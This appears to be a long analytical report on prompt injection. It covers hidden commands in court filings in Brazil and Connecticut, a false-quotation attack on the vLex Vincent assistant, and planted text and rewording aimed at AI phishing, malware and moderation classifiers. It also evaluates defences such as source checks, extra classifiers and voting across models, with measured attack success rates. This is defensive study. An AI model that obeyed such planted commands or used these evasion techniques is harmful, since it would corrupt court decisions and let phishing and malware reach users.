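|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Command to respond superficially | Command to agree with the filing | False witness quotation containing web page code |
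| Between the document and the model | An alert and a block by the court's AI system | The court gave filings to no model | Nothing that stopped the text |
| Possible effect of the output | A weak defence or a slanted draft judgment | A slanted analysis by another party's AI tool | Code running in the user's browser |
| Outcome | Fine and suspension | Loss of electronic filing | The company fixed the flaw |

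### The petition in Parauapebas

A man who had driven machines and tractors on a farm in the Brazilian state of Pará sued his employer for overtime and other payments. His opening petition contained a command, in white type on a white page, for any AI system to answer the petition superficially and not challenge its documents, regardless of any other instructions.

Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, a generative AI system that helps judges and staff analyse filings and draft decisions. A regional labour court in the south developed it, and the national council for labour courts adopted it nationwide, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. According to the court in Pará, Galileu issued an alert and blocked the suspect content, and a person checked the finding before the judge acted on it. The court changed the font colour to reveal the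 command.

The reports do not explain how Galileu recognised the text. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Daniel Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, doubts that Brazilian court systems generally filter hidden text automatically. He finds no sign of such filters in their public documentation and says their protection comes mostly from human review and activity logs. The Parauapebas case shows that Galileu can catch a plain command in white type, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of hidden commands Galileu catches, because commands it missed would not have led to a judgment like this one.

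Human review is a weak safeguard against this command, which was to leave something out. National rules require judges to review AI output critically, but a draft with no challenge to a doubtful document can look complete to a judge who has not examined that document. Jones Walker argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal whose instructions the model followed.

On 12 May 2026 the judge, Luis Carlos de Araujo Santos Júnior, fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250 (US$16,000). He did so under Article 77 of the civil procedure code, which lets courts impose fines of up to 20% for acts against the dignity of justice. The article normally exempts lawyers and leaves their discipline to the bar. In a passage quoted by Sagin, the judge reasoned that the exemption protects lawyers' independence when they represent a client, and that sabotaging the court's systems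 is not representation. He did not punish the worker, because lawyers draft petitions and clients have no direct part in it.

He also held that the offence was complete when the lawyers filed the document, so nobody had to prove that the command had affected anything. It had caused no concrete harm in this case because the employer had not defended the claim, so there was no defence for an AI tool to weaken. According to Sagin, the absence of harm helped determine the size of the fine but did not prevent one.

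The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge. In O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they say that the command concerned the employer's defence, which lawyers write, and that they were protecting their client from AI. The wording partly supports them, since defendants "contest" petitions in Brazilian procedure. But sabotaging an opponent's work is also dishonest, and the judge had named both the opponent's and the court's AI tools as possible targets. One of the lawyers said separately that she had not had access to the case file before the judgment. The Pará bar suspended both for 30 days, and they said they expected the courts to reverse the decision.

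### The motion in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group over access to health records, privacy and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, a request to win because the other side has failed to respond properly. Near its beginning and end, the motion contained instructions in white text for any AI model reviewing it to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's earlier refusal.

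The court found the text because two of Elliott's filings had more white space than his others. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* gives the type size as 3 points and Jones Walker gives it as 4, while the decision's term, as quoted by Alston & Bird, is "tiny-point". Accounts also differ on whether the judge or another court employee first noticed the extra space.

Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott's next filings contained more hidden text, including a greeting and a link to a scene from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Spader wrote that the new messages were not attempts to influence a ruling, though a summary of the case on Mondaq could give the impression that they repeated the original command. He still counted them against Elliott, who had sent them after a warning.

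Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and Spader had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He nevertheless sanctioned Elliott on 6 August. He began by reasoning that a filing is a communication to the court and the opposing party at the same time. Its integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A hidden command breaks that premise by adding a second message that the opponent cannot see or answer.

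Spader compared this to an ex parte communication, in which one party contacts a judge about a case without the other party's knowledge. Courts generally forbid such contact, even if the message is true, because the other party loses the chance to reply. He also asked readers to imagine a party secretly having an automated agent contact a juror during a trial. The comparison with a judge or juror fits best where a model helps to decide a case, and less well where the opposing party's lawyer uses the model, since that lawyer does not decide the case. The command would still deceive the lawyer, however.

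The failure of the command was no defence because, in Spader's words, "the wrong lies in the attempt". He reasoned that a concealed falsehood is improper even if the intended victim never reads it. The rule is also practical. A court that punished only successful commands would need proof that the hidden text had changed a model's output, which is hard to establish because the same model can answer differently when given the same document twice. The opposing party might not know that anyone had used a model.

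The command may still have had a target. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that Spader, in the order that called Elliott to explain himself, acknowledged that opposing parties and their lawyers may use AI tools. Spader later described the command as "aimed at whatever tool any reader might use". Jones Walker describes the command as having reached nothing, which is accurate for the court but unproven for the defendant's lawyers.

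The court may also be more vulnerable to hidden instructions than a ban on AI review suggests. According to the National Law Review, Spader acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare the decision and checking their work himself. If a judge gave such a tool the text of a filing, the tool would also receive any hidden command in it, so the court's protection depends partly on how individual judges use these tools.

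### An old duty and a new rule

Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI only weeks earlier. Section 4-9 of its Practice Book requires people who use AI to verify the citations and evidence it produces. Zeller explains in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions* that the rule addresses bad output from a person's own tool but does not cover text planted to corrupt the output of someone else's. Spader noted the gap and relied on the older duty of candour, which requires honesty towards the court.

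Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, also report that Spader found the conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification required by section 4-9 and an older section, 4-2(b). The new rule seems to have supported the sanction but not to have been enough on its own. This suggests that other courts may not need a special rule to act. Spader found no American decision directly on the subject and cited the Parauapebas decision.

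### The claim of an audit

Elliott told 404 Media that the command was an "audit" of the court's systems with only two possible outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI system would encounter it, confirming that the court used one.

The first half failed when a person discovered the text without using AI. The second half has the same weakness as the defence of hidden requests for praise as honeypots, because the command favoured its author and a ruling for Elliott would not have shown that a model had read it. He also left out a third outcome, in which a model obeyed the command and the defendant lost a ruling without knowing why.

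Spader did not believe the explanation and called the conduct dishonest. He added that even if Elliott had meant it as a joke, it "defies logic" to hide jokes in filings that make serious allegations.

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single trial with no reported comparison to a copy without the hidden text, and Spader had also denied the motion, so the ruling may simply reflect a weak argument. ChatGPT's claim that it ignored the text is also poor evidence, because it came after a question that mentioned prompt injection. In the experiments on medical papers, DeepSeek often reported planted text and still followed it.

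### Vincent and the false quotation

The incident with the greatest potential for harm was an attack on Vincent, vLex's AI assistant for legal research, and involved no court. *CaseBreak*, published in December 2025 by the security company PromptArmor (which shares its name with the detector), describes the attack. It begins when a lawyer uploads a document from the internet, such as a study of case law. The document contains a false witness quotation in white type, and the quotation includes code for a web page.

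The lawyer then asks Vincent to list the document's direct quotations. Vincent includes the false one, and the lawyer's browser treats the code in it as part of vLex's page. The code loads an attacker-controlled website, which covers the conversation with an imitation of the vLex login screen. If the lawyer types a password there, the attacker receives it.

Jones Walker treats this as the same attack that the two courts faced, but the Brazilian and American filings gave a model commands, whereas the witness quotation only had to look like a quotation. Vincent did what the lawyer asked, so a model trained to ignore commands in documents could have produced the same output. The quotation would also have passed a source check, though comparing the parsed text with the visible page could have exposed it.

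The last chance for software to stop the attack came after the model had answered, when the application could have displayed the output as plain text so that the browser would not run any code in it. The lawyer would then have seen a strange quotation full of symbols instead of a login screen.

The researchers also got scripts in Vincent's output to run in the browser. Because vLex stored conversations, a script could run again each time someone opened the chat. The researchers warned that attackers could have used this to steal the tokens that keep a user logged in. The first edition of their report called the problem "remote code execution", a term that often means control of a company's servers. The later edition, *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, clarifies that they found no server control and no leak of data between customers.

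vLex fixed the flaws before the researchers published. They also advise organisations to restrict access to collections that may contain untrusted documents, and to forbid uploads from unverified sources on the internet. The second measure would not cover everything a litigator reads, because opponents' filings and even a client's own papers can contain hidden text.

### Whom a penalty can deter

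Brazilian authorities have continued to punish lawyers for hiding commands in filings. In June 2026 a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). The same month the bar in Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated another case (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). On 30 July the Paraíba bar upheld the suspension of two more lawyers (PB Agora, *Mantida suspensão de advogados que usaram prompt oculto de IA na PB*, 2026). Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes then fined a lawyer over a petition for a defendant in the 8 January case (Freitas and Ramalho, *Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*, 2026). Some of these lawyers may have filed their petitions before the fine in May, so the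 cases do not prove that it failed to deter anyone.

A fine deters lawyers from hiding commands in filings only if courts catch enough of them. Suppose a lawyer receives 30% of whatever the client wins, and a hidden command would raise the expected award by 5% of the claim. The lawyer's expected gain is 0.3 × 5%, or 1.5% of the claim. A fine of 10% of the claim outweighs that gain if courts catch more than about 15% of attempts. The threat of suspension from practice lowers that threshold. Nobody knows what share of attempts courts catch, because a command that worked might leave nothing unusual in the ruling.

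Lawyers are good candidates for deterrence because they sign their filings and need a licence to work, whereas a litigant like Elliott has no licence to lose. Spader let his case continue but withdrew his right to file electronically, so he must now bring paper copies to the courthouse. This works partly as input sanitisation, since white text does not show when printed on white paper. Elliott objected that faint grey text could survive printing and scanning, and OCR can indeed read some near-white text that people cannot see.

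Penalties also require a decision about intent. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from a judicial body in the state of Minas Gerais, treats citing a case that an AI made up as negligence, but treats a hidden command as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. The court system of the state of Acre adopted this position in July, along with a security protocol, in *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026). Presuming intent is reasonable when the command was written for the case at hand. It is riskier when a lawyer signs a colleague's draft or attaches someone else's document, because the lawyer may never have seen the hidden text.

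Fines cannot deter an attacker the court is unable to identify. Someone who plants a study of case law does not have to sign it, appear before a judge or know which lawyer will download it. Fraud laws may apply to the theft of a password, but investigators would still have to identify the thief.

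## Messages, malware and posts written to mislead AI classifiers

Most people who send phishing emails or spread malware are never prosecuted, because nobody knows who they are. Email providers and online platforms therefore rely on classifiers, programs that label each item as, for example, "phishing" or "legitimate". Some of these classifiers are now language models. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, 55% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the security company Mimecast used some kind of AI to detect threats, up from 46% a year earlier.

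Classification is extraction with a single field in the schema. A purchase order may still expose an inflated invoice total, but if the model mislabels a phishing email, the filter delivers it and the attacker needs nothing more from the model. The attacker also doesn't need to succeed often. Someone who sends a million messages and gets 1% past the filter reaches 10,000 inboxes. Attackers can also test messages on their own account with the same provider, which gives them much quicker feedback than a supplier gets from unpaid invoices.

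### Commands and rewording

An attacker can add text that commands the classifier to return a harmless label. The alternative is meaning-preserving rewording, which replaces the document d with a version d′ such that

m(d′) = m(d), but f(x, d′) ≠ f(x, d)

Here m(d) is what the document means to its human reader, and f(x, d) is the label the model assigns. An attacker who edits a phishing message has to keep the request to click a link or send money, and one who edits an abusive post has to keep the insult. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) gives an example in which changing one neutral noun in an insulting sentence switched a classifier's label from toxic to non-toxic.

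Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested both methods on the same emails. They took 200 phishing emails that three models had all classified correctly and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business language with the same requests. They discarded failed rewrites, which left 189 emails. They then tested each email with six planted texts, one at a time, for 1,134 tests. Some of the texts were commands and others were false claims. The table gives the share of emails that the models labelled safe.

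| Version of the phishing email | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Reworded, with planted text | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The planted text made the attack less successful on two of the three models and slightly more successful on the third, Grok. Claude mislabelled 33 of the 1,134 emails, but would have mislabelled about 144 if the text had had no effect. Those two models probably treated the planted text as another sign of phishing.

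Hasan and colleagues also added one command to 1,000 original phishing emails and report success rates of 4.2% for GPT-4o, 1.3% for Claude and 12.3% for Grok. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers give no miss rate for the same emails without the command, so some of the "successes" may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

### Malware with a message for AI analysts

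Security analysts use language models to explain what a suspicious program does, so the program's author can leave text in it for the model to read. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained text telling any AI reading the code to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

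The attempt failed against both models Check Point tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which carried on with the analysis. Two models are a small test, and the malware was unfinished. It set up resources that it never used and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point could only guess why the author had included the passage, and suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

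Skynet also checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, because analysts often run suspicious programs in one to observe them safely. Check Point notes that hundreds of such evasion techniques appeared after these test environments were introduced, and it expects techniques for evading AI analysts to multiply in the same way.

*ALIBI* (2026) describes an attack that contains no command. The planted text presents the malware as a legitimate security component and gives innocent reasons for functions that often appear in malware. The model follows its instructions and reasons through the evidence, but still reaches the wrong conclusion. This is data injection, so training a model to ignore commands would not address it. The cover story is hard to check when real security software uses the same functions, whereas models could check the false comments about a security audit against the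 code.

### Web pages and emails since then

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page selling "military glasses". The page contained 24 planted texts, hidden in different ways, which told an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed success against a working advertising checker, although it used the word "bypass" in its heading. Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of the planted instructions that Unit 42 found on the web.

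Phishing emails more often contain harmless filler text than instructions to an AI filter. IT Brew reports that attackers put an Adidas newsletter in one email and a whole romance novel in another, in type too small to see, apparently so that an AI filter would find mostly harmless text. Luke Wescott of Sublime, the email security company that found the emails, said, "We did not see it work." The method is older than language models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls it hidden text salting and reports that attackers widely use it to get malicious emails past filters.

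Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a different case that Sublime also caught. An email with a link to a fake document contained a block of text that imitated the information a browser gives its AI assistant. They interpret the text as an attempt to confuse an AI scanner, but acknowledge that it could also be a tracking marker. It might also be a leftover from an assistant the sender had used. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

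None of these reports documents a successful attack on a deployed classifier. That is weak evidence that such attacks fail, because a security company mostly learns about the messages its own products catch.

### A controlled test on 2,000 phishing pages

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, measured how planted text affects models that look for phishing websites. They imitated the login pages of ten well-known brands, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and created 2,000 pages by inserting each of 25 texts in each of eight places. The model received each page's HTML, a screenshot and the web address, and returned a yes-or-no label with a reason.

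Without planted text, all four models labelled every page correctly in five trials. The next table shows the share of pages they labelled correctly with planted text. The detailed prompt explained how to inspect the page's address, code and appearance. InjectDefuser is the researchers' own defence.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.1% | 89.9% | 99.7% |
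| Grok 4 Fast | 34.9% | 23.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.3% | 24.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.3% | 44.6% | 63.3% |

The pages should have been easy to identify, since each was presented as a famous brand's page but had a random string of letters as its address. The most effective texts said the page existed for training or research. With the minimal prompt, these texts succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast.

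Other texts were meant to make the model refuse to answer, return the wrong format or write until it ran out of space. Koide and colleagues count every missing or invalid label as a successful attack, because it breaks an automated system. The damage depends on how the next program handles unlabelled pages. A refusal is as useful to the attacker as a false label if the program lets those pages through, but it only causes a delay if the program blocks them or holds them for inspection. Constrained decoding would prevent many of the format errors.

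InjectDefuser combines three measures. It surrounds the page with markers that contain an unpredictable code and warns the model not to accept the page's claims about itself. It looks up the brand's real web addresses in a list that the attacker cannot edit. It also checks the output against the schema. The results are for all three measures together, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

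A defence could improve these figures just by labelling more pages as phishing, so Koide and colleagues tested the models on 250 ordinary websites from the less visited end of a list of the top million. The table gives the share that each model wrongly labelled as phishing.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
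| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

Gemma's improvement came partly from flagging sites more readily in general, but GPT-5's did not. With the defence, Gemma wrongly flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2% of them, but that was only three sites, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 3.5%.

Koide and colleagues also made 225 altered versions of 25 real phishing pages that every model had classified correctly. With InjectDefuser, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.9% of the time on these pages, compared with 0.3% on the imitation pages. Attacks on the other three models succeeded less often on the real pages, at 48.0% versus 61.7% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20.4% versus 36.7% for Gemma 3 and 25.8% versus 26.1% for Grok 4 Fast. The two tests used different mixtures of planted text, which may explain some of these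 differences. Koide and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the defence, and stronger attacks would probably succeed more often.

In a smaller test, the models only had to extract the brand name from a screenshot. Faint text on the page changed GPT-5's answer in 5 of 40 cases. Some answers named organisations that existed only in the planted text. A wrong brand name can cause errors in any program that uses it, even one without a language model.

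### Evidence the sender cannot easily change

A phisher can write anything in an email but has less control over the sending domain's history, the network the message comes from, or which addresses belong to a bank. A classifier that uses these features has evidence that rewording the email cannot change.

Microsoft (2026) describes how this evidence helped against a campaign of emails offering business loans, which sent over two million messages a day at its peak. The senders put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters searching for those words would not find them. Security researchers had publicised these characters as a way to hide commands from people, but the emails Microsoft sampled contained no commands. Microsoft's other checks, such as the reputation of senders and links, flagged more than 99% of the messages without having to detect the invisible characters.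 One of those checks is a form of redundant extraction, in which the filter takes a picture of the message and reads the visible words from it.

Filtering by reputation also has limits. The campaign used about 150 new domains on its first day of heavy use and sent its messages through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good reputation. Other phishers, as in the campaign that Scholten and Filar describe, take over real business accounts and benefit from the accounts' history.

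InjectDefuser's address list has a related weakness, because the attacker writes the page title and description that the program uses to identify which brand to look up. If the program finds no brand there, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

Attackers also can't easily drop some content, such as the action a phishing email asks for. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of AI-written phishing, found that rewriting can defeat detectors by changing the wording while keeping the requested action. It recommends modelling the intent and the request instead of the wording. But the rewritten emails that escaped detection also tended to make the request less explicit, so some would still be hard to detect by looking for requests.

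### Adding a conventional classifier

Conventional classifiers learn which words, links and other measurable features are common in spam. They do not follow commands aimed at a language model, and neither do the older scrapers of personal web pages.

Suppose a system blocks a message when either a language model or a conventional classifier flags it. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of attacks that the two miss, F₁ and F₂ are the shares of legitimate messages they wrongly flag, and their errors are independent, then

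attacks missed = m₁m₂

legitimate messages blocked = F₁ + F₂ − F₁F₂

If two detectors make errors independently, with miss rates of 10% and 20% and false alarm rates of 1% and 0.5%, blocking every message that either one flags lets through only 2% of attacks but blocks about 1.5% of legitimate messages. Blocking only the messages that both flag reduces the share of legitimate messages blocked to 0.005% but lets through 28% of attacks.

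In practice, the two classifiers' errors are not independent, because the same rewording can mislead both. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites experiments by Afane and colleagues in which rephrasing by a language model substantially lowered detection by Gmail's spam filter, two other established filters and conventional machine learning models. Hidden padding can also dilute the words a conventional classifier counts. A second classifier therefore helps more when it uses different evidence, such as the sender's history, than when it reads the same text.

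Cleaning a message's text before classifying it can help. In one test from *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), attacks that changed about 11% of the words lowered a detector's accuracy from 63.5% to 27.1%. When the text was cleaned first, the detector correctly classified 158 of the 181 altered messages that had misled it.

### Text addressed to an AI as a warning sign

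Text that tells a spam filter what to conclude can help expose a malicious email, because honest senders have little reason to include it. Scholten and Filar list the hidden text among the main signals that led Sublime's system to flag the email, along with an unfamiliar sender, a suspicious redirect and an unrelated conversation pasted below the message. Hasan and colleagues also found that planted text made reworded phishing easier for two models to catch.

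Treating text addressed to an AI as a sign of an attack also produces false alarms. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found many harmless instructions to AI systems on the web, including pranks and requests that a summary tell readers to check the facts. Google also found that malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A filter that blocked every page with text addressed to an AI would block Unit 42's article about these attacks, which begins with a directive to AI agents and then displays a long series of malicious examples.

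Microsoft had a similar problem with invisible characters. Its first rule flagged every message that contained one, including messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis use the same characters. After excluding the flags, Microsoft discovered the loan campaign through a sudden rise in matches, from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to over 1.3 million the next day. The campaign accounted for roughly 96% of the flagged volume.

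Rules that look for text addressed to an AI will miss attacks that rely on rewording, because they contain no such text. The rules will also miss cover stories like the one in *ALIBI*, which can pass for ordinary documentation.

### A million messages a day

Suppose a company receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are phishing. Its model catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest, the rate that Koide and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on websites. The model flags about 12,000 legitimate messages a day, so most of its flags are false, as with the résumé detectors, and only about one in 13 is correct. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, the company needs about 54 people working eight hours a day.

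The company can reduce this work with a lightweight first stage that checks senders and links. Suppose this stage clears 98% of the legitimate messages and 5% of the phishing. The model then reads about 20,000 legitimate messages and 950 phishing ones. At the same error rate, it wrongly flags 240 legitimate messages, so about four in five of its flags are correct and five people can check them. However, the first stage lets through 50 phishing messages that the model never reads. The real result would probably be worse, because the model is more likely to wrongly flag the kind of legitimate messages that the first stage doesn't clear.

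A first stage also saves computing time. GPT-5 with InjectDefuser took an average of 14.65 seconds per website. At that speed, checking a million items a day would require about 170 checks running in parallel at all times.

Automatically blocking messages that contain text addressed to an AI would not work well. If a company received 1,000 phishing messages and about a million legitimate ones, and such text appeared in 5% of the phishing messages and one in 10,000 of the legitimate ones, a rule that searched for it would flag 50 phishing messages and about 100 legitimate ones. The company could instead use the rule to raise a message's risk score or to send the message to a person for review.

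*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes a common arrangement on online platforms in which an automated moderator labels each post as safe or unsafe and may pass the post to a person when its confidence in the label is low. An attacker can avoid this review by making the model assign the wrong label with high confidence, as the false claims about training pages may have done. A safer rule would also send an item to a person when the model's label conflicts with the sender's history, the output breaks the schema, or the item contains text meant for an AI.

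The number of uncertain cases also depends on the language of the messages. When Hasan and colleagues translated 170 legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's average false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 24.1%, GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7% and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. A company that planned its review team around English messages could hold back a large share of its legitimate mail in other languages.

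## Extracting more than once: source checks, repeated runs and votes across documents

Many extraction systems can compare a record only with the document it came from. A source check does this by looking for text in the document that supports the record. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, built a detailed set of source checks and measured the effect of planting sentences in a document.

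### Planted permissions that pass the checks

Their pipeline turns policies written in ordinary English into access rules that software can enforce. A rule might let the chair of a conference's programme committee assign reviewers to papers. If the software enforces a false rule, someone gains access they should not have.

The pipeline correctly extracted between 97.3% and 99.6% of the sentences in four sets of requirements that had not been manipulated, including those for CyberChair, a conference management system. A program then tests the rules in five ways. Among other things, it checks that every policy sentence appears in at least one rule, that every rule cites the sentence it came from, and that no permission contradicts a prohibition. When Habib and colleagues corrupted the rules in 918 ways, the checks caught 915 of them. Some of the corruptions were permissions that no policy sentence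 supported, and the checks caught all of these once the researchers had made every rule cite its source.

Habib and colleagues then planted 24 sentences in the CyberChair document. Some granted a false permission openly, some granted one indirectly and some contained commands. The pipeline produced the permission the attacker wanted for 16 of the 24 (67%) and a well-formed rule for 19. With so few sentences, the true success rate could be from about 47% to 82%. Habib and colleagues do not report separate results for the three types.

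The checks accept all 19 rules because each rule cites a sentence that is in the document. A source check can expose a value that the model invented, since no passage supports it, but here the attacker supplied the passage. The requirement that every policy sentence appear in a rule also helps the attacker, because the program would report the planted sentence as missing if the model ignored it.

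The check for contradictions could catch a planted permission if the document also prohibited the same action. CyberChair's document contains no prohibitions, so the check had nothing to compare the planted sentences with. A similar check could catch a raised total on an invoice that lists its charges separately, though the joiner can raise the charges too.

An attacker could also exploit the checks without using false statements, because they rarely detect when the model broadens a rule, for example from one field of a patient's record to the whole record. They caught only 11 of 120 such errors, and Habib and colleagues warn that some wording makes the error more likely. An additional test, which looks for a more specific item in the cited sentence, flagged 114 of the 120 errors but also wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.3% of the sound rules. It would not flag a planted sentence that openly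 grants access to the whole record.

### Three readings of one false sentence

Redundant extraction might seem to offer more protection, because the attacker has to mislead several models instead of one. Suppose three models read the same invoice, and the association records whichever total at least two of them return. If the false total fools each model with probability p, and the models' errors are independent, it fools the majority with probability

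3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term is the probability that it fools exactly two models, and the second is the probability that it fools all three. With p = 0.2, the result is 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104, so the vote roughly halves the attacker's chances. With five models, the probability falls to about 0.058.

If all three models believe the same false sentences, however, the attack fools all of them 20% of the time and the vote gains nothing. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three react identically to a share s of the documents and independently to the rest. The probability of a false majority is then

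sp + (1 − s)(3p² − 2p³)

With p = 0.2 and s = 0.5, this is 0.152, so the vote removes only about a quarter of the successful attacks.

An attack also makes models return the same wrong answer. Models that misread an invoice with no planted text may return different numbers, such as 4,130 and 4,780, so no false value wins the vote, but models that take the figure from the joiner's planted line all return 6,180.

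The association could instead accept a total only when all three models agree, and have a clerk check the rest. This would let through only 0.8% of the attacks if the models' errors were independent, but still 20% if the models shared every error. The clerk would also have to check about 14% of honest invoices if each model independently misread 5% of them.

In Habib and colleagues' pipeline, one model classifies each sentence, and a group of models votes on those it is unsure about. Together with later corrections, the vote raised accuracy on three of the documents from 80.8–84.0% to 97.3–99.6%. But the models vote on what kind of rule a sentence states. The correct answer for a planted permission is "permission", so even a perfect vote would keep it. A clearly worded planted sentence might also never reach the vote, because the first model would be confident about it. Sending every sentence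 to the vote would cost about $0.20 a sentence, compared with $0.005 for the rest of the pipeline.

### How often models share a mistake

Ordinary agreement between models says little about shared errors, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that leaves out the cases where both are right:

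shared error = (both wrong, with the same answer) / (at least one wrong)

Suppose two models each record a false total on 20 of 100 altered invoices. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four invoices and at least one will be wrong on about 36. The measure is then 4/36, or 11%. If they both return the same false total on 12 invoices, the measure is 12/28, or 43%.

Even without an attacker, models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, so replacing a group's weakest model with a better one could make the group's errors less independent. The paper also found correlated errors when models assessed résumés.

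When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

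The closest measurement of voting under attack is of models that grade answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates for committees of different sizes.

| Models in the committee | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 39.4% ± 6.8 |
| 5 | 26.8% ± 6.1 |
| 7 | 19.3% ± 5.5 |

By comparison, the strongest attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single model. In preliminary tests, committees of models from one family gained much less from voting. The paper attributes the benefit of mixed committees to differences between architectures, but judging by the size of the fall, the larger committees probably also included models that were harder to fool. Three independent models would produce the first figure if the attack fooled each of them about 43% of the time. Seven such models would still return the attacker's grade about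 35% of the time, well above the measured 19.3%.

The same study found that attacks often transferred from one open model to another, with success rates of 50.5% to 62.6%. In the example with p = 0.2, if an attack that fools one model has a 55% chance of fooling the next, s in the formula above is about 0.44 and the majority records the false total about 15% of the time, compared with 10.4% for independent models. The study's attacks inflated grades, which requires the model to misjudge an answer. Recording a false total only requires it to copy a number, so transfer rates for extraction could be higher or lower.

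The calculation also assumes that all models are equally vulnerable, but their vulnerability varies widely. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on software agents, found success rates of 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If these three voted and their errors were independent, attacks would win the vote about 18% of the time, more than twice as often as they fooled Claude alone. Claude's resistance also reduced its performance on ordinary tasks, where its score fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Before adding a second and third model, an organisation should measure how each one does alone on documents like its own.

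### Asking the same model again

Running one model several times is a less resource-intensive form of repetition. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that generates three to five responses with different random settings and chooses among them based on their safety and consistency.

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs helps against attacks that only work occasionally. An attack that succeeds in 20% of single runs will succeed in a majority of five runs about 6% of the time. For an attack that succeeds in 80% of single runs, the figure rises to 94%, so voting makes a reliable attack more reliable. Many attacks on extraction work reliably, including most of those that succeeded in Liu and Ming's tests of altered PDFs.

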